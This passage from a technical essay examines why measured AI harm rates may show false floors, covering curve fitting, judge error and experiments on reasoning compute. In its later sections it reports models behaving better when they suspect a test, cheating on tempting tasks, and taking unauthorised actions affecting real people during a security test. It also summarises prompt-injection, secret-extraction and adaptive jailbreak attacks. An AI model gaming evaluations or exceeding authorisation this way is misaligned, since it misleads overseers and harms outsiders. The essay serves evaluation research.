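| 1,000,000,000 | 0.045% | 0.0002% | 0.35% | 0.03% |

The logarithmic curve does best here, although its formula is as wrong as the other two. A different hidden curve, such as one with a real floor at 0.2%, could have produced similar counts but made the logarithmic curve do worst.

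Stretched exponentials, of the form A·exp(−b·C^γ) with b and γ positive, bend the other way on a log-log plot. They get steeper as compute grows and eventually fall faster than any power law. For example, 0.1·exp(−0.9·(C^0.2 − 1)) falls from 10% at C = 1 to 0.68% at C = 1,000. A power law through those two points would give 0.047% at C = 1,000,000, about 3,000 times the true rate. Fitting a power law plus a constant to such data gives a constant of zero, since no positive constant can produce a downward bend. If there were also a small floor, its upward bend could partly cancel the downward one and leave something close to a straight line, so an estimate of c = 0 doesn't prove that the floor is zero.

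Some curves begin almost flat and only later settle into a power law. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) uses one for the loss of a classifier trained on D examples:

L(D) = E + (L₀ − E)·[δ/(D + δ)]^β.

L₀ is the loss before training, E is the constant and δ sets where the decline begins. Without E, the equation has the same form as the harm rate in the gamma mixture described earlier. If a developer fits a plain power law plus a constant to data that include the flat beginning, the early bend can hide a later levelling off. One solution is to measure the two ends directly. L₀ is the expected loss of uniform guessing, and the study proposes getting E from a single long run that has stopped improving. For harm rates, measuring the model before mitigation is easy, but confirming that a long run has levelled off is hard because the rate may still be falling too slowly to see.

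If the estimated constant depends on which stretch of the curve the developer uses, it may be false. When the curve is a power law plus a constant, the three-point formula for a persistent fraction gives the exact constant from any three points equally spaced on a log scale. For the true rates in this example, the formula gives the following estimates.

| Budgets used | Estimated constant |
|---|---|
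| 1, 10, 100 | 0.40% |
| 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.27% |
| 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 0.17% |
| 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 | 0.09% |

The fitted constant keeps falling to just below the lowest measured rate as the budgets grow, whereas a real floor would stay the same. Detecting this pattern in real counts takes far more data than fitting one curve, but a developer who finds it has good reason not to report the constant as a floor.

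### What loss curves show about fitted constants

Researchers have much more experience with fitted constants in training loss. Their standard formula, the Chinchilla law, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is now the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data and E is the irreducible loss, the constant that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.

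Leaving out the constant can badly distort the rest of the fit. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted published losses for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Omitting the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the mean squared error almost tenfold. They conclude that a loss curve should bend on a log-log plot and that forcing a straight line through it underestimates the exponent. The effect is milder in the simulated harm rates, where the exponent is 0.52 without a constant and 0.65 with one.

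That is a good argument for allowing a constant, but it doesn't make the constant's value trustworthy. Barkeshli and colleagues tested one alternative, an exponential plus a constant, and the power law plus a constant usually had a mean squared error 5 to 100 times lower. But an exponential approaches its limit very quickly, so this result is only weak evidence against curves that decline slowly.

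#### The constant moves when the formula changes

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested a small change to the Chinchilla law. They raise the two falling terms, added together, to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Both formulas were fitted to two large collections of training runs. Every fit used the same optimiser and the same measure of error.

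| Training runs | Constant E, Chinchilla law | Constant E, with the power k | Fitted k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.41 |
| SK-Grid, full grid | 1.75 ± 0.02 | 1.14 ± 0.06 | 0.31 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across five refits on different subsets of the data. In the Chinchilla fit to the Farseer runs, the constant's standard deviation was only a few percent of its value, yet changing one exponent in the formula almost eliminated the constant. Refitting the same formula to different subsets can't reveal errors that come from the choice of formula.

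On the largest held-out runs in SK-Grid, the new formula's average error was also lower, at 0.70% against 5.17% for the Chinchilla law, even though the Chinchilla law explained over 99% of the variance inside the tested range. Videau and colleagues explicitly decline to take this as evidence that the irreducible loss on the Farseer data really is close to zero. A smaller k makes the falling part of the curve flatten more slowly, so that part can account for loss previously attributed to the constant. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent.

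A formula can forecast harm rates at held-out budgets to within 1% and still leave the floor undetermined if those budgets are far below the level at which the floor dominates.

#### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even with a single formula, different fits can match the data almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examines how far apart such fits can be. The usual fitting procedure starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the best result. It may miss a better fit, and it doesn't identify other fits that are almost as good.

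Their alternative divides the space of possible parameters into boxes. For each box, it calculates the smallest error that any curve inside could have, and it discards the box if that error is larger than the error of a fit already found. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats. The final boxes contain every nearly optimal curve, and the spread of those curves at a larger budget shows how uncertain the forecast is.

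In a simulated example, two fits both had errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the range of the training data, their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real collections of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve differed by factors of 14 to 146. The range for the real data could be wider still, because the box method was too slow there and the extremes came from an ordinary search instead.

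These ranges aren't confidence intervals, because a 1% tolerance in fitting error doesn't correspond to any particular probability, and Mlodozeniec and Frei treat each measured loss as fixed, ignoring randomness between training runs. Poor optimisation also causes part of the spread on real data, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. A developer should look at all the curves that fit about as well as the best one. In the simulated harm data, the best pure power law reaches a rate of 0.2% at a budget of about 1,800, while the best curve with a constant never reaches it.

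#### Different samples, different constants

Sampling noise adds to the problem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated the same scaling law several times from independent samples, each with 128 training runs for models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart further out, because a long extrapolation eventually depends almost entirely on the constant, and the estimates of the constant varied greatly.

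Lourie and colleagues also give an example in which this changes a practical decision. They compared pre-norm and post-norm, two designs of the transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that differ in where they place a normalisation step. Pre-norm had the lower loss over the tested sizes. When they let each design have its own constant, the fitted curves crossed beyond the tested range, and post-norm eventually had the lower predicted loss. When they fitted the same measurements with one shared constant, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm, mainly because it did better where the curves were reliable and was easier to tune.

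A developer comparing two safety methods could face the same choice. If the methods have separate floors, the one that looks worse today may be better at large budgets, and an assumption about the floors could, without anyone noticing, determine which method the developer picks.

### Removing the constant by differencing

Since the constant is so hard to estimate, some researchers remove it from the fit. If the loss is a constant plus a falling part, subtracting the loss at one budget from the loss at a smaller budget cancels the constant exactly. *Predictable Scale* (2025) does this with training data. It takes the loss at D and at a fixed multiple λD:

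L(D) − L(λD) = B·(1 − λ^−β)·D^−β.

The difference is a pure power law, so it forms a straight line with slope −β on a log-log plot. The line gives β and B, and subtracting the power-law term from the measured losses then leaves the constant.

Videau and colleagues use a more flexible version, the dominated-pair method. They take every pair of runs in which one run had at least as large a model and at least as much data as the other, and reached a lower loss. They fit the falling part of the formula to the differences within these pairs. They then subtract the fitted falling part from each run's loss and take the median of the remainders as the constant.

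The method reduced the Chinchilla law's error on the largest held-out runs from 2.46% to 0.79% for Farseer and from 5.17% to 3.67% for SK-Grid. It didn't consistently help Videau and colleagues' own formula, which already predicted well. When they fitted that formula only to low-compute runs at the edges of the Farseer grid, the error on the largest runs rose from 1.57% to 5.87%. They think much of the benefit for the Chinchilla law came from no longer having to estimate a poorly determined constant. They also note that taking pairs gives more weight to the extreme runs, which helps a formula with the wrong overall shape.

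Differencing adds no information about the floor. The constant still has to be estimated after the fit, and every error in the falling part affects that estimate. Differencing also can't distinguish a constant from a component that changes slowly. In the simulated harm data, the slow component falls only from 0.50% to 0.35% between C = 100 and C = 1,000, so subtraction cancels most of it, and the developer would then count it as part of the floor.

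Subtraction also magnifies noise. The counts 200, 50, 17 and 9 give successive differences of 150, 33 and 8. The last difference matters most for judging whether the curve is levelling off, but its standard error is about 5, more than 60% of its value.

### Why harm rates are harder than losses

A training loss is an average over a very large number of predicted tokens, each of which contributes a number rather than a yes or no. Forecast errors below 1%, such as some in Videau and colleagues' work, are meaningful only because the loss is measured that precisely. A harm rate based on 9 harmful outputs has a standard error of about 33% of the rate. Reducing that to 1% takes around 10,000 harmful outputs. At the true rate for C = 1,000, a developer would have to label about 2.3 million outputs to find that many. If researchers can't agree on the constant in a loss curve with hundreds of precise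 measurements, a developer with a few noisy harm rates should expect to do worse.

The constant also plays a different role in a loss than in a harm rate. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a positive loss, equal to the entropy of the text. Barkeshli and colleagues roughly estimate this as 3.18 for the web text they used. Nobody needs to test whether that constant is zero, and an error of 0.01 in it would hardly matter. For a harm rate, a constant of zero is one of the two hypotheses, and an error of 0.01 is one harmful output in every hundred. The floor a developer cares about may be a thousand times smaller than that. A floor that small is close to zero, the lowest possible rate, and this boundary changes the statistical test. Counts of harmful outputs are also lowest there, and a slow decline looks most like a constant.

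## Measurement errors that imitate a floor or hide one

The curve fits above treat every label as correct, but in practice a judge flags some harmless outputs and misses some harmful ones. An error rate too small to matter when 10% of outputs are harmful can determine the whole shape of the curve when only 0.001% are.

### How a judge creates a floor

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Flags come from both groups, so when the true harm rate is p, the observed rate is

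p_obs = Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, while the true rate follows the power law 0.1·C^−0.5.

| Mitigation compute C | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.109% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.101% |

In the last row the observed rate is about a hundred times the true one, and fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The observed curve has levelled off near 0.1%, although the true rate is still falling.

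Rearranging the formula shows why this is hard to notice:

p_obs = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p.

If p is a power law, the observed rate is exactly a power law plus a constant. A likelihood-ratio test would correctly find a constant of 0.1%, and the estimate would be the same whichever budgets the developer used. Comparing estimates across budgets can therefore reveal a slow decline mistaken for a floor, but it doesn't help here. Missed harms distort the observed rate much less, because they can lower it only by the share missed, while false flags can multiply it many times over. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that for rare harms the false-flag rate dominates the relative error.

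To check for this error, a developer can run the judge on outputs that people have confirmed are harmless. If the harm curve levels off near the share of these outputs that the judge flags, the plateau probably comes from the judge. By the rule of three, showing that the false-flag rate is below 0.001% requires 300,000 harmless outputs with no flags.

### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978:

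p = (p_obs + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

With the exact values of Se and Sp, this recovers the true rate in every row of the table. But the developer has to estimate both from a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs labelled by people as well as by the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

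[p_obs(1 − p_obs)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of test outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set. Testing more outputs shrinks only the first term. The third term is negligible for rare harms, so the uncertainty that remains after testing many outputs is about specificity.

With 10,000 harmless calibration outputs, that term alone gives a standard error of 0.035 percentage points, 35 times the true rate in the last row. Cutting it to half the true rate would take about 49 million human-labelled harmless outputs. People could reach the same precision without the judge by labelling 400,000 test outputs. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly. The judge in this example meets that condition only if the true rate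 is above about 0.14%.

The correction can also create a false zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative examples, so its estimated false-flag rate was 3.2%. The study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below that estimate. A developer who did the same would see the corrected harm rate reach zero at the budget where the observed rate fell to 3.2%. But with only 3 errors in 94 examples, the true false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. The study includes this uncertainty in its intervals by resampling the calibration results, and a developer should do the same before drawing conclusions from a corrected rate of zero.

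All of this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration outputs and the test outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration set for several models depends on this assumption. Each mitigation budget in effect produces a different model, so it is safest to recalibrate the judge at each budget.

### Measured error rates

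A false-flag rate of 0.1% is optimistic compared with published checks. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, had annotators label 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that the annotators labelled safe (13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 that they labelled unsafe (1.6%). If that false-flag rate held for ordinary outputs, a perfectly safe model would appear to have a floor at 13.7%.

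The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) missed more. The paper compared it with two safety experts on 270 responses and reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. These are shares of all 270 responses, so they can't be used in the correction. The paper's other figures imply that the judge missed 26 of about 195 unsafe responses and flagged about 10 of 75 safe ones, about 13% in each case.

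Attacks make judging harder. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs from attacks on four open models. The StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used, had flagged all of these outputs as harmful, but only 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Some of the attacks try thousands of variations on a request and so collect false flags, so the 22% figure may not apply to plain requests. Because nobody labelled the unflagged outputs, the study can't show how much harm the judge missed.

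It also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these outputs, and they did little better than guessing. This result somewhat overstates the problem, because one judge had already mislabeled every harmless output in the selection as harmful. The variation in accuracy between models is more worrying for anyone comparing budgets. On plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

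Judges can do much better in other settings. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested a judge on English, Chinese and mixed-language requests. The judge's verdicts on harm agreed closely with a human annotator's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### What human review can repair

A developer can have people read every flagged output and keep only the flags they confirm, instead of correcting the rate with a formula. With ten million outputs at a true rate of 0.001%, the judge in the worked example flags about 10,090, of which 90 are harmful. Reading all the flagged outputs removes the false floor and gives an estimate of 0.0009%.

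The reviewers have to be very accurate, though. If they wrongly uphold 1% of the false flags, they add 100 to the 90 real ones and more than double the estimate. At that rate, review makes the false floor a hundred times lower but doesn't remove it. Slipping known harmless outputs into the pile measures how often reviewers make this mistake.

Reviewing flagged outputs can't recover the harmful ones that the judge never flagged. If the judge misses 10% of harmful outputs at every level of mitigation compute, the whole curve is 10% too low but keeps its slope on a log-log plot, so the error hardly matters. If the share it misses grows with mitigation compute, the measured rate falls faster than the true one. Where people disagree about what the policy forbids, even careful review can leave a plateau in the measured rate.

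### Zeros and minimum values on a log scale

Two habits of analysis, both meant to keep zeros off a log scale, create a false floor even when every label is right.

Two habits in handling data can make a falling rate appear to have a floor. One is leaving out zero counts. An estimate from n outputs is either zero or at least 1/n, so if the analyst drops the zeros, every remaining estimate is at least 1/n. The other is clamping, which means raising every estimate below some minimum to that minimum. The table shows the average result of each habit when the true rate is 0.1·C^−0.5 and the developer runs many tests of 10,000 outputs at each budget, perhaps on different training runs.

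| Mitigation compute C | True rate | Average with zeros dropped | Average with zeros raised to 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0158% | 0.0118% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0105% | 0.0055% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 0.0051% |

In the last row, 99% of the tests find no harmful outputs. Dropping them leaves only the 1% that find any, and nearly all of those find exactly one, so the average settles at one in 10,000. With a single test per budget, the curve usually stops early, and any point that remains at a large budget is much too high.

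The same thing happens when the estimates are query risks. In a plot comparing importance sampling with ordinary sampling, Angell and colleagues excluded queries with an ordinary estimate of zero and clamped the rest to a minimum of 10^−6. They disclose both choices, which matter little in a plot meant to show whether two methods agree. But averaging clamped risks at each mitigation budget would keep the measured harm rate from ever falling below 10^−6.

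A developer can detect either error by changing the setting that causes it. Doubling n halves a floor caused by dropped zeros, and lowering the minimum lowers a floor caused by clamping, but neither change moves a real floor. Better still, the developer can avoid both errors by fitting the counts with the binomial likelihood and plotting each test with no harmful outputs as an upper bound of 3/n.

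### Harms that the judge stops catching

Other errors make a harm rate seem to fall when it hasn't. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.1% but the judge's sensitivity drops from 90% to 20% as mitigation compute grows. The measured rate after human review of the flags then falls from 0.09% to 0.02%.

This could happen if mitigation removes the obvious harms first. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A sensitivity of 20% is also plausible. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which checked AI agents handling transactions, caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had found. It flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help in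 that case, because it turns an observed rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less.

People can check this directly by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs at each budget. In this example, reading about 3,700 at the largest budget would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed harm. At much lower harm rates, people would have to read too many outputs, but the developer can still measure sensitivity by planting known harmful outputs among the others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar when it tested a monitor for cheating on evaluations against examples that people had identified. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cheating.

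Planted examples contain only known forms of harm, so the developer should keep adding new forms that human readers or attackers find at larger budgets. Agreement among several judges is a poor substitute for these additions, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judges were sometimes almost unanimous about a type of request and still consistently wrong.

### Mitigation tuned to the test queries

A harm rate can also fall only on the test queries. The simplest cause is that the test queries, or close copies of them, end up in the safety training data. The measured rate may then approach zero while the rate on other queries levels off above zero.

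Reporting only the best of several versions can have a similar effect, even without any training on the test set. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a mitigation, all with a true harm rate of 0.1%, and tests each on 10,000 outputs. The expected number of harmful outputs is 10 per version, but the lowest of the 20 counts averages about 4.6. If the developer reports only that version, its harm rate appears to be about 0.046%. Developers who try more versions at larger budgets would see the reported rate decline even if none of the versions worked any better.

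Retesting the chosen version on fresh outputs exposes the luck in such a selection, but not training on the test queries. Detecting that training requires new queries from the same distribution, which the developer keeps out of both training and selection. If the gap between old and new queries widens as C grows, part of the decline is specific to the test set, so the gap should be measured at every budget. Rewording the old queries is easier than collecting new ones, but it is a weaker check because mitigation tuned to a topic may also cover the new wordings. Rewording alone can also change a query's risk greatly, so the evidence to look for is a change in the gap across budgets rather than a large gap.

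### Models that suspect a test

Even with fresh queries and a perfect judge, a test measures only how a model behaves during the test. If the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its harm rate in use will be higher than the measured rate. Suppose the rate is 1% when the model suspects nothing and 0.1% when it suspects a test. If the share of test runs in which it suspects a test grows from 10% to 96%, the measured rate falls from 0.91% to 0.14%, although neither underlying rate has changed.

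AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the model took the test for ordinary use. They also can't learn much by comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones, because only 4% of runs were unsuspicious. The figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested that often, that it changed its behaviour as a result, or that it behaves badly in use.

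Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Investigators inspected the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts a judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

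It isn't obvious whether a model's belief that it is in a test raises or lowers the measured harm rate. In a cybersecurity test that AISI ran with internet access, an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. Believing that nothing is real can therefore make a model behave worse, and a test would then overstate the harm rate in use. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

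Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

One way to investigate is to run the same task with and without an explicit cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. For the cue, peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

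| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, the newer model seems to cheat about 87% less than the older one, compared with about 40% less without it. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative, but it shows how an obvious test can exaggerate progress between versions.

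A small difference between the two conditions would be less informative, because the model may already suspect a test without being told. More realistic tests help, and AISI has built a tool that simulates deployment settings. The most direct check is to label a random sample of outputs from actual use and compare its harm rate with the rate on similar test queries, at more than one mitigation budget. If the test rate keeps falling while the rate in use has levelled off, the model may be recognizing the test, or the mitigation may have been tuned to the test queries. Replaying queries from actual use in the test environment can help separate these explanations. If the model gives fewer harmful outputs to the same queries there, the queries can't be the cause of the difference.

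## What experiments on mitigation compute have measured

Most researchers who have varied mitigation compute wanted to know whether a mitigation works, not whether there is a floor. They therefore typically tested a few budgets, with a few hundred items at each, and rarely fitted a curve with a constant term. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve in *No Safe Dose*, but they varied training data, not compute.

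The table describes the tests with the clearest sample sizes. In the first three rows, compute means reasoning before the answer, and in the last row it means adversarial training. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports the test in the third row, which used models that read images.

| Study | Models | Compute budgets | Items per budget | 95% upper bound if no attack works |
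|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba and colleagues, human attackers | o1-preview | Five levels of reasoning effort | 80 | 3.8% |
| *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* | 12 open models | 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens | 450 to 570 | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| McDonald and colleagues | Five image-reading models | Answers of up to 5 or 500 tokens | 200 | 1.5% |
| Howe and colleagues, reanalysed by Canale | Eight Pythia classifiers | Up to 5 rounds of training (largest model) or 60 (smallest) | 500 | 0.6% |

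None of these studies reports a fitted floor, and none of the tests could have detected a small one. A model with a harm rate of 0.2%, the floor in the earlier pair of worked examples, would produce no harmful outputs on a 500-item test 37% of the time.

### Longer reasoning on tasks with clear rules

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues published experiments on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker controlled a marked passage that the model had been told to ignore, and the attack's success rate fell toward zero, as described earlier, at any fixed attack strength. They also had the model answer questions from web pages containing planted instructions, and the success rate of these attacks reached zero in most settings.

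According to one paper, a model needs four things to resist an attack. It must be able to separate instructions from data, a policy must exist, the model must know the policy, and it must apply the policy correctly to unfamiliar cases. The paper presents evidence that longer reasoning helps with the fourth. If some failures come from the other three, more reasoning might not reduce them, and the harm rate would level off at the rate of those failures.

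Two of their results complicate the meaning of C in these experiments. First, longer reasoning helped on average but not in every case. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Plotting harm against the reasoning actually used would therefore mix the effect of compute with that of confusing inputs, so C should be the effort setting the developer chose.

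An attacker can also change how much reasoning the model does. One attack got the model to reason less, and it worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. Even if a developer allows a large reasoning budget, the model may not use it on an attacker's queries, where it matters.

The test with human attackers gives actual rates. Forty people attacked o1-preview without knowing its reasoning level, until they had found 20 successful prompts for each of the five levels. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each level on the 80 prompts that had worked against the other four. The last two columns show hypothetical patterns for comparison.

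| Reasoning level | Average attempts per successful attack | Transferred prompts that worked | Steady fall of 16% per level | Plateau from level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 21% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 22.6 | 19% | 18% | 20% |

The results for transferred prompts seem to plateau at about 20%, but a steady fall fits about as well, because with 80 prompts the 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 11% to 29%. The average number of attempts jumps at level 5, which suggests a continued fall rather than a plateau, but that average is based on only 20 successes per level.

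The design may also exaggerate the decline, because it tested the lowest reasoning level on prompts that had succeeded against more reasoning, and the highest level on prompts that had succeeded against less. The levels are only ranks, so calculating an exponent from this table would require knowing how much compute each level used.

### Ambiguous policies

Requests for misuse were an exception, because an adaptive attacker kept succeeding on them. Zaremba and colleagues allowed this attacker, a program, up to 25 attempts per request, and it usually succeeded within a few.

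Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's own policy. Many of the requests were for information with both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker often began by removing the harmful purpose, and the model could then answer without breaking its policy. But the grader compared the answer with the original request and counted it as harmful. In one example, the attacker asked how people used to plagiarise academic work without being caught, and the model listed methods such as copying and paraphrasing without attribution. The grader marked this as help with wrongdoing, though Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in it.

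A mismatch like this produces a floor by simple arithmetic. Let d be the share of queries on which the model's policy allows an answer that the grader counts as harmful, and suppose the model always gives that answer. If r(C) is the harm rate on the other queries, then

p(C) = d + (1 − d)·r(C).

With d = 5% and r(C) = 0.2·C^−0.5, the measured rate is 24% at C = 1, 6.9% at C = 100 and 5.2% at C = 10,000. More reasoning makes the model follow its own policy more reliably but doesn't reduce the 5%. The 5% differs from ordinary judge error because the grader may be applying its standard perfectly. As compute grows, the harm rate levels off at 5% under the grader's definition of harm but falls to zero under the developer's.

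An adaptive attacker makes the problem much worse by searching for disputed queries. Even if d is tiny in ordinary traffic, it can be close to 100% among the queries the attacker sends.

Another of their tests supports this explanation. They combined 60 requests that clearly broke OpenAI's content policies with a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. Robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. Reasoning may have helped here because a fixed attack can't keep adjusting a request until it finds a loophole.

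*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* also found little change on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of 450 requests at every limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The paper suggests ambiguity as one plausible reason. Another is that a model may decide whether to refuse almost immediately, so extra reasoning doesn't change the decision. The test can't separate these explanations because it didn't use a set of requests on which people agree.

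### When more reasoning backfires

The open models in that study behaved more like o1 on attacks with clear rules, where the prompts explicitly told them to ignore any instructions inside a block of data. QwQ-32B followed the planted instruction about 65% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 25% of the time with 16,000. Attempts to extract a secret from its instructions succeeded about 40% of the time with 100 tokens and 20% with 16,000.

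These gains are useful but slow. If a power law fit the two figures for planted instructions, its exponent would be about 0.19, and reducing the rate from 25% to 1% would take about 27 million times as many tokens. A curve with a floor at 20% would fit both figures equally well. The difference between such a slow decline and a floor hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for longer reasoning.

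These rates count failures only in the final answer. When the study counted failures anywhere in the reasoning, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, the share of cases in which the reasoning carried out the planted instruction rose from about 10% at 100 tokens to over 80% at 16,000. On harmful requests, robustness dropped by 20% to 40%.

The paper's explanation uses the same formula as repeated attempts at a query. If every token has at least a probability q of being harmful, whatever came before it, then a chain of L tokens contains a harmful one with probability of at least

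1 − (1 − q)^L.

With q = 0.0001, this chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It approaches 100% as the number of tokens, L, grows, so more compute makes the model steadily less safe by this measure.

Part of the result is true by definition, because a longer chain contains the shorter one and so can't have a lower chance of including a failure. It is less certain that this chance approaches one, since that depends on q, the risk at each token, staying above some positive number. Once a model has started refusing, it may become less likely to fail with each further token, and if the risk falls fast enough, the total chance of failure stays well below one.

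An attacker who wants a password or dangerous instructions could copy them from the model's reasoning, even if the final answer is a refusal. But an attacker who needs the model to act on a planted instruction gains little from seeing that instruction in the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning helps only partly. Attackers in a public competition got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that call external tools while reasoning can also do damage before they answer. In a simulation with 750 test cases, the Phi-4 reasoning model made no unsafe tool calls with 100 tokens of reasoning, but made them in about 13% of cases with 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, and the prompt told it that it could write the calls.

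The definition of the harm rate therefore also needs to specify whether "output" includes the reasoning and any actions taken during it. With the same model and the same increase in compute, the harm rate can fall under one definition and rise under the other.

### A plateau that depends on the base model

Zaremba and colleagues got weaker results for attacks on images than for attacks on text. They tested a version of o1 that reads images on 200 pictures with small changes designed to fool image-reading models, and reported that accuracy improved consistently as the model reasoned more. McDonald and colleagues interpreted the same results as a plateau. The attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest compute shown.

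McDonald and colleagues suspect that reasoning can't help much if the model misperceives the image. They propose that extra compute adds more robustness when the model's training data resembles the parts of the attacked input. If so, adversarial training should make later reasoning more valuable.

One experiment used three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model chose a label from 30 options, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 500 tokens.

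| Adversarial training | Wrong on attacked images, no reasoning | Wrong on attacked images, with reasoning | Wrong on clean images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 55.5% | 18% |
| Some | 44% | 34.5% | 29% |
| Extensive | 38% | 27% | 27.5% |

Only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly at the 1% level that McDonald and colleagues chose. But the model without adversarial training gained 6.5 points and the most robust model gained 11, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 images. Measurements at two budgets also can't show whether any of the models had reached a plateau.

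Better support comes from a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens made it significantly more robust only after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. In another test, they repeated a defensive instruction up to five times and counted how many steps a strong attack needed. The average number of steps rose from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for the one without adversarial training.

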